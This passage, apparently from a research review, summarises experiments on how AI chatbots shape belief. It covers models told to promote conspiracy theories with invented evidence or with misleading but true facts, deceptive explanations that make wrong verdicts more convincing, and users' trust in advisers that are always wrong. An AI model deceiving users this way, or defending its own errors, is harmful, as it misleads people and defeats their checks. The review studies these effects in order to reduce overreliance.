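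|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

The models were not consistently better at changing beliefs when they argued for the truth, except when GPT-4o had instructions to be accurate. GPT-4o's normal safeguards also made hardly any difference.

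Participants did not seem to notice that they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and rated the two versions of the AI as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. One likely reason is that the misleading AI supported a theory they already found plausible, while the accurate one told them they were wrong.

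Still, in the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The difference was larger when people wrote imaginary social media posts in the fourth experiment. The share who said they would probably post something in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation, and rose by at most 9 points with any model after a conversation promoting the theory. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, though nobody had to post anything.

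### Whether a correction undid the harm

Before they left, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below that level. One person's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

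This shows that the new beliefs were not hard to correct, at least within the first few minutes. But the conditions were very favourable. The correction came immediately, answered the exact claims the person had heard, and followed an admission that the AI had probably misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get any of these. The experiments also ended after the correction, so they don't show whether it would work as well on a belief held for months.

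### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This reduced its power to promote conspiracies from 11.9 points to 4.6, but had no detectable effect on its power to debunk them.

The instruction made the model less persuasive in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really try, and belief fell by 14 points. In these conversations, it often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as before. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the 7-point drop in its persuasive effect, and the conversations in which it did not argue for the theory account for the other 3.

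Accurate claims could still mislead. A model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, which researchers call paltering. For example, it might truthfully list secrets a government has kept to imply that it is probably keeping another. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard GPT-4o, people who heard the case for a theory became 11.5 points more confident in it, almost the same as the average increase. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation may therefore find little to correct.

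GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved as if it already had the instruction to be accurate. It argued for the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, even though it was allowed to invent evidence, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points on average. An instruction to be accurate helps when the people running a chatbot want it to be accurate, but someone who wants to mislead can leave it out or use another model.

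### Do more persuasive models become less accurate?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults either were in a control group or talked to one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a position on one of 707 political issues. Most of these positions were opinions about policy, which a fact-checker couldn't call true or false. The researchers used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

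Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than giving information.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to produce less accurate claims. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. At 25 claims rather than 10, a person would hear more accurate claims (about 15 rather than 8) but also more inaccurate ones (about 10 rather than 2).

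Training had similar effects. When the researchers used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade, open-source models became 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the conversations persuade. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 points. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is also not inevitable, since training open-source models to imitate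 earlier persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate and no less persuasive.

Political opinions also drifted back more than conspiracy beliefs did. A month later, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained. This may be partly because people can remember the specific error in a debunked factual claim, while new arguments from either side can still change their opinion about a policy.

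### Good evidence or the appearance of it

The early experiments show that conspiracy believers respond to what looks like evidence, since the dialogues became much less effective without it. They don't show that the evidence has to be good, though they seemed to at first. *Just the Facts* compared arguments with and without facts, but did not test whether false facts would have worked just as well.

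The experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that they often would, at least for people who haven't made up their minds. In the first three experiments, a participant typically received 12 or 13 checkable claims in a conversation of five or six minutes, or about one every 25 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to look them up. People can judge whether an argument is relevant, specific and consistent with what they already know, but a fluent model's argument can be all three and still be wrong. People who read wrong verdicts from He and colleagues' chatbot were in much the same position.

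Truth has an advantage mainly because there are usually more good facts against a false theory than for it. A model limited to accurate claims therefore debunks conspiracy theories as well as one without that limit, but promotes them poorly. A model that can invent evidence doesn't have this difficulty. Big changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, which suggests that people can also recognise a strong case to some extent, though not well enough to protect most of them from a misleading one.

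The results are less alarming for ordinary fact-checking because the models that promoted conspiracies had been instructed to, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a rumour normally gets an honest attempt at an answer. The danger is greatest when whoever controls the chatbot wants to mislead people, or when it has been tuned to persuade with too little regard for accuracy.

In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their conspiracy beliefs more. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that people with more trust in AI moved further in whichever direction the model argued, so trust offers little protection against being misled. Frequent users of AI moved less in both directions.

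## What happens when the AI is wrong and explains itself

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, whether or not anyone asks, so a chatbot argues for its verdicts even without instructions to persuade. When a verdict is wrong, those reasons can either reveal the mistake or make it more convincing.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed people an AI answer with a visible mistake. According to the answer, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could divide the two figures and find that the true share is about half, which they couldn't have done if the AI had only answered "yes".

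Readers can't spot other mistakes from the text alone. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT argue for the false claim that former New York Yankees manager Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. ChatGPT gave the correct dates for his time with the team, then repeated that he ranked third. He ranked fifth, but a reader who doesn't follow baseball would see nothing wrong with the explanation.

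To learn whether explanations do more good than harm, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI is wrong. They can plant errors or select ones the model makes on its own.

### Explanations compared with source passages

Si and colleagues used ChatGPT's own errors. They asked 80 people recruited online to each judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them as hard to judge as possible.

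One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw two arguments by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. The model was GPT-3.5, which was given the same ten paragraphs and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, about the same as people who read the passages (73%) and well above those who saw only the claims (59%). They also took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for people who read the passages. But these averages combine claims ChatGPT got right with claims it got wrong, and the results differ between the two.

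| What people saw | Correct judgments when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct judgments when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Compared with seeing the claim alone, people were 26 points more accurate when the AI's explanation was right and 14 points less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted about 65% of the wrong verdicts. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so there is little sign that the wrong ones made them suspicious.

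When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (41%). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Presenting both sides removed much of the harm from wrong verdicts, but also much of the benefit of right ones. People had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could often argue well for the wrong side, as it did for Joe Torre's ranking. Sometimes it couldn't, and both arguments reached the same conclusion, which gave readers a useful clue.

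Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Unlike people who saw explanations, those who saw only passages never saw a verdict, so they may have done better on ChatGPT's errors because they read the evidence or because they hadn't seen a wrong answer.

### What a false explanation adds to a wrong verdict

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its verdict. The 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the other also saw a reason generated with GPT-3.

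The researchers estimated that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or over 40% each.

The false explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Honest explanations may also have had less effect simply because people are fairly good at judging headlines without help, so an honest explanation often confirms what they already think.

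Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if everything in the explanation were true. For instance, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, would hold an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. GPT-3's explanation for why it was true described a bus tour for a campaign with a different name, which wouldn't show that the event existed even if the tour did.

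People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation supporting them was logically invalid. Validity had no reliable effect on belief in true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them. That could help with some errors, but an explanation can be logical and still rest on an invented fact. For example, the claim about Joe Torre followed logically from his ranking third, but that ranking was invented.

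People who did well on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not reliably better protected against false explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to judge the headline.

GPT-3 is an old model, and the researchers picked its best explanations, so these effects may be larger or smaller with current chatbots. But newer models can also produce persuasive arguments for falsehoods, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. Researchers can also make mistakes when planting errors. The earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included trivia questions, and one of its examples marks as true the statement that an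 aircraft's black box is black. Black boxes are orange, so the "deceptive" explanation was the correct one. The main results don't depend on the trivia.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

If explanations mislead because readers can't see the evidence behind them, showing that evidence next to the explanation might help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that people could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People had five minutes per claim and could either use the AI's verdict or choose to "do more research".

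The experiment varied three features and tested every combination (a 3×2×2 design). The AI's verdict was right or wrong, and its stated certainty was above or below 50%. Depending on their group, people saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, or only the verdict and the percentage.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
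|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often the groups used the AI's verdict could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't make people noticeably more gullible or help them spot wrong verdicts, but they led people to open fewer documents. Some readers apparently treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence, and doing so did them no measurable harm in this experiment.

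Warren and colleagues argue that easy access to the evidence kept people critical. That is plausible, since 205 of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and people reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. The explanations also referred to specific parts of the documents, which made misreadings easier to spot. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

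Participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts in this experiment, while those who read explanations in Si and colleagues' older experiment accepted 65%. This comparison also makes the 36% look better than it is, because Si and colleagues' participants had to answer true or false. Participants in this experiment could choose "do more research" without deciding that the AI was wrong, and they didn't have to do the research.

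The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Participants disliked this and tried to guess how reliable each document was, often by looking for statistics. A document with invented numbers might therefore have seemed as reliable to them as one with real numbers.

### A faster check that misses more errors

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw evidence with people who saw only an explanation. The 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly taken from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible errors. For an article about protecting birds in Scotland, one wrong answer gave the study's location as Alberta, Canada.

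To check each answer, a third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted answers and how often it judged them correctly. If R is the share of right answers a group accepted and W the share of wrong ones, then:

acceptance = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × W

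accuracy = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × (1 − W)

Solving these two equations gives the last two rows of the table.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

People shown explanations accepted about three times as many of the AI's wrong answers as people shown passages. They also accepted nearly all of its right answers, which offset most of these errors. Overall accuracy therefore did not differ reliably between the groups, and measuring it alone would have missed the problem.

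People who saw explanations also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who saw the full article and 4.3 among those who saw passages. The AI's answers were equally good in all three groups. People didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the articles or passages.

The study's design probably exaggerates the harm. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, but it mostly defended answers that people thought it was checking independently. The result therefore applies best to a chatbot that defends its own mistake. A second AI that actually checked the first would catch at least some of the errors.

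All three groups were about equally accurate when judging answers that were simple facts, such as a location. The explanations lowered accuracy mainly on lists and summaries, where a reader has to combine information from several parts of the article. Readers who had the full article judged these most accurately, perhaps because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

### How accurate an AI has to be for explanations to pay off

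Explanations lead people to accept the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so their value depends on how often the AI is right. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with explanations did 14 points better than people with passages when the AI was right and 40 points worse when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations and passages would work equally well if the AI were right about 74% of the time (40 ÷ (14 + 40)). The same calculation for Si and colleagues' experiment, with differences of 8 and 19 points, gives about 70%.

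The two figures are surprisingly close, given how different the experiments were. The chatbots tested by He and colleagues were right on 80% to 91% of headlines, which is above both figures. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people responded as they did in Irons and colleagues' experiment, they would be correct on 92% of answers with explanations and 84% with passages.

Like the earlier break-even estimates, these figures assume that improving the AI doesn't change how people respond to it. But a better AI may make subtler mistakes, which would be harder to catch in any format. Reading an accurate chatbot's explanation is probably still a good choice for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, and quickly, but someone whose job is to catch the chatbot's mistakes should read the source.

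### Detail and confident wording

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested which features of an answer change people's minds. They asked 304 Americans how likely a series of claims were to be true, showed them an AI's answer to each, and asked again. In a second task, the same people rated opinions. Some answers contained one fact and one citation, while others had several of each, plus statistics. The wording was hedged ("it might be"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

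Detailed answers were more likely to make people switch sides, but emphatic answers were no more likely to do so than hedged ones. Across both tasks, neutral answers moved belief towards the AI's position by an average of 15.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.2 for emphatic answers and 10.6 for hedged ones. Compared with neutral wording, hedging therefore reduced the AI's influence on belief by about a third, and emphasis did not increase it.

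Hedging may also push some people away from the AI's position. People moved away from it in 19% of all cases, and 39% of those cases followed hedged answers, compared with about 30% each for neutral and emphatic ones. Misunderstanding explains part of this, because people misidentified which side the AI was on in almost 10% of cases and were then much more likely to move away from its position.

In the fact-checking task, the AI was always right, and the share of claims people judged correctly rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment can therefore show the downside of hedging when an answer is right, but not how many errors hedging prevents when an answer is wrong. The effect of detail is worrying, as are Danry and colleagues' results, because a language model can supply facts and figures for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one.

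### What each remedy costs

A useful remedy for overreliance makes people reject more of the AI's wrong answers without also rejecting many of its right ones. Hiding the AI's answers would eliminate overreliance, but people would also lose all the benefit of the right answers.

Links to sources come closest. Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions and an AI answer to each, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Adding an explanation to a bare answer increased agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. Adding links instead increased agreement with right answers to 73% and reduced agreement with wrong ones to 68%. (People agreed so often with wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

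The next table compares this result with the alternatives from the other experiments. It shows how each change affected the accuracy of people's answers, in percentage points, and the level of AI accuracy above which the change does more harm than good.

| Change | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Improves accuracy overall if the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add links to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | +6 | +10 | At any rate |
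| Add links to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +2 | +6 | At any rate |
| Add passages to an explanation (Si and colleagues) | 0 | +8 | At any rate below 100% |
| Show passages instead of an explanation (Si and colleagues) | −8 | +19 | Less than 70% of the time |
| Show passages instead of an explanation (Irons and colleagues) | −14 | +40 | Less than 74% of the time |
| Argue both sides instead of one (Si and colleagues) | −14 | +21 | Less than 60% of the time |

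Replacing an explanation with passages or with arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but also made people reject more correct answers. Passages are the better of the two. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people did about as well with passages as with two-sided arguments when ChatGPT was wrong, and better when it was right, though passages took longer to read. Adding passages to an explanation did not reduce accuracy, but the 8-point gain could be due to chance, and reading both took 2.7 minutes per claim.

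The links helped even though people clicked on one in only 22% to 28% of cases. If the whole 10-point improvement when the AI was wrong came from cases where people clicked, clicking must have changed their answer in more than a third of those cases. That is possible, because the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the AI's wrong answer. Public chatbots, however, sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say. Citations also didn't stop people from following the wrong verdicts of He and colleagues' chatbot.

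Explanations can also discourage people from checking. In Kim and colleagues' study, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came without an explanation or links, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation and 47% when it came with links.

**Stating uncertainty** works only if the AI is more uncertain when it is wrong. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 63% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had balanced the certainty levels so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right.

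Even a meaningful warning can lower accuracy. Suppose an AI hedges on the true-or-false claims it is most likely to get wrong, and is still right on 60% of those where a reader disagrees with it. Readers who stick to their own view because of the hedge would then be right on only 40% of those claims. The hedge helps if they look the claim up instead, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which wording such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to do that.

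**Asking people for their judgment first** is meant to make them think before the AI influences them. Danry and colleagues describe a food-choice experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of limiting access to an AI's advice so that people had to reason for themselves. This reduced overreliance, but people found it more demanding, which could put them off using such a system. Overreliance may also have fallen only because people followed the AI less in general.

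Having people judge a headline before they see the AI's verdict is not enough to protect them from its mistakes. Participants in Danry and colleagues' study rated every headline before seeing the AI's feedback, and those in He and colleagues' study did so before using the chatbot. Both groups still followed wrong verdicts. The hybrid confirmation tree is a stronger version of this idea that keeps human and AI judgments separate.

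General warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and seem to be the weakest. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to false information from AI. In one experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

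More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail detected more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. A fact-checking chatbot could show a similar warning about claims only a few hours old.

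## Trust and skill over repeated use

Most experiments so far have measured how people respond to a fact-checker that is new to them. Someone who asks the same chatbot about the news every day could learn how often it is right and rely on it accordingly. Regular use could also improve or weaken their own ability to check claims.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how good an adviser is. Participants first answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had two possible answers, and participants got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and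 answered them again.

In the first experiment, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer even if it was false. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. These conversations covered questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly.

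The fifth conversation, which served as the test, covered a question the participant was unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer. The adviser argued for the correct answer about half the time, regardless of its earlier record, so a difference between the groups would show that people had learned from the earlier conversations.

The 123 students in experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in experiment 2 never did. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

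| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When people received feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, although only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically reliable. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had made no mistakes.

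Even the 61% is higher than chance would explain. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched answers by chance, because they were so unsure of their first answer. An adviser that was always wrong therefore still had some influence, even though anyone who had noticed the pattern could have chosen the opposite answer.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison in experiment 3, randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by making the fifth question one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with the adviser, while others only saw a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer.

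| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Again, the adviser's record made a large difference when people got feedback, but no reliable difference when they didn't (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance).

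### When a good record misleads

Feedback made people less likely to be misled by the bad adviser but more likely to be misled by the good one. When the adviser had always been right until then, feedback raised the share of people who gave up a correct answer on its advice from 38% to 67%.

Trusting the adviser was still reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few attempts, adds one success and one failure to the record. An adviser that has been right four times out of four then has an estimated accuracy of 5 in 6, or 83%, and one that has been wrong all four times has 1 in 6, or 17%. Participants with feedback had also learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, which puts their own estimated accuracy at 50%. If a participant and the adviser disagree, and nothing else is known, the probability that the adviser is right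 is therefore 83% in the first case and 17% in the second.

By this rough standard, the 67% who followed the good adviser made a sensible choice, although the advice turned out to be wrong. The 21% who followed the bad adviser relied on it too much, as did the 61% in experiment 1. People learned from feedback how accurate the adviser was on average, but they couldn't use that to identify which of its answers was wrong. The same applies to a chatbot that is usually right about the news, and users are more likely to accept its next mistake when its record is better.

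### How much the truth helps

People might recognise individual errors even without feedback if false claims are harder to defend. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were more persuasive, but only to a limited extent. They pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments, because the adviser's record could not explain a difference between true and false answers in those conversations. The models persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one.

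Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were sure of their answer. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

In experiment 3, the advantage appeared in conversations but not with one-line hints. Arguing for a false answer may expose its weaknesses, at least to someone who knows enough to see them.

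People who resisted false answers did not later distrust the adviser. In experiment 3, some participants had conversations with the adviser without feedback. In the first four conversations, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet on the fifth question, the adviser that had always been wrong was no less persuasive than the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

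### Comparing AI with human advisers

Experiment 4 recruited adults online instead of students. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, whom the researchers told which answer to defend. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. People already favored the AI in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them in that conversation, 83% of people followed the AI and 50% followed the human.

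A good record increased people's reliance on AI more than their reliance on human advisers. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the human advisers were not experts. They had just struggled with the same questions, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a fluent AI more than a stranger who knows little about the subject, but not that they would trust it more than a professional fact-checker.

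The researchers did not tell participants whether the adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI.

Being right also made more difference to how persuasive human advisers were than to how persuasive the AI was. On the fifth question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. The AI persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but it fits the results of the conspiracy dialogues, in which models were often as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for the truth.

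### What people say and what they do

At the end of experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life. They gave the adviser that had always been wrong 2.5 out of 7 and the one that had always been right 4.1. Yet 61% of them had followed the bad adviser on the last question. Some may have become wary only afterwards, since they saw the correct answer before giving their rating.

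Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, found a similar gap between how participants rated the advisers and how often they followed them. Participants noticed that the good adviser made fewer mistakes than the other two, rating the frequency of its errors at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for each of the others. But they followed all three equally often. A survey in which people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they ignore what chatbots tell them.

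People were also bad at working out why an adviser was wrong. In experiment 1, someone had instructed the bad adviser to mislead people, but they thought it was about as likely that it had made honest mistakes. Someone who mistakes deliberate deception for error may keep using a chatbot that is working against them.

### How far these results apply to news

The evidence that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, because everyone in the online experiment received feedback. The questions were also unlike news claims. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. People rarely have strong feelings about that question, and they might resist a chatbot more on a political claim.

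Participants were also not allowed to look anything up, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Someone who checks a chatbot's sources, or who has more at stake, could discover its errors sooner.

Another difference is that the model was told to persuade and allowed to invent evidence. A chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake may defend it less skilfully, or give it up when challenged. Even with these instructions, the models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood. On the other hand, an adviser that is always wrong should be unusually easy to detect, because it gives users far more clues than a news chatbot that is wrong about one claim in ten.

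### Why news readers rarely find out who was right

In the experiments, feedback was immediate, clear and authoritative. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes trust in chatbots as a loop in which people use the system, gain experience with its answers and adjust their trust. If the results of Jones and colleagues carry over to everyday use, this loop may not work well when people can't tell whether an answer was right.

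People who use AI to check news often can't tell whether its answers were right. They tend to ask about things they don't know, so errors are hard for them to notice. During a war or disaster, reliable evidence may take days to appear, and by then they may have forgotten the question. Community notes often arrive many hours after a post, so someone who asks Grok about a new post would have to return later to see whether a note contradicts the answer.

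Some political disputes are never settled in a way that both sides accept. When a news outlet or fact-checker settles a question, a reader who distrusts that source may not treat its answer as feedback. The chatbot errors that become widely known are likely to be the most embarrassing ones, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary claims.

Chatbot companies could provide some of this feedback themselves, for example by notifying users when later evidence contradicts a verdict they received. The companies would have to keep rechecking old answers and draw attention to their own mistakes.

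### How trust changes after a visible error

Feedback can also make people overreact to a single error. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. Only some then learned whether the couple had wanted a second date. The AI was a conventional statistical model that was right about 79% of the time.

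Feedback increased overall reliance on the AI by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which makes sense because the AI was usually more accurate than the participants. But when people had moved towards the AI's prediction and it turned out worse than their own, they relied on the AI less in the next case. Their next prediction also tended to be less accurate, because the AI was still better than they were on average.

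The feedback also made people's responses more extreme. Suppose someone puts the chance of a second date at 50% and the AI puts it at 70%. People who got feedback more often went past the AI's figure, for example to 80% (21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback). They also more often moved in the opposite direction, for example to 40% (7% compared with 3%). These responses help explain why feedback improved accuracy only slightly, and did so reliably in only one of the two experiments.

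Ahn and colleagues found that feedback built trust in a good AI, whereas Jones and colleagues concluded that people mostly start with high trust in AI and then lose it. The two results are compatible because, in the conversations, people already followed the AI so often at the start that their reliance had little room to grow. Both studies suggest that trust responds to the errors people notice, so one obvious mistake may reduce trust in a chatbot more than it should, even though many hidden mistakes don't reduce it at all.

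### A month of checking news with AI

People might learn to check claims by watching a chatbot do it, and so benefit even when the chatbot isn't available. Rani and colleagues tested this in their month-long study of 67 people from the United States and Britain, who took part in three sessions. The news items were pictures with headlines, some real and some AI-generated.

In each session, participants first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and had instructions to persuade people who were wrong.

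| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the AI's help compared with before it | +21.3 points |
| New items judged alone right after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged alone at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

The study's summary gives the first two changes as percentages, but they are percentage points.

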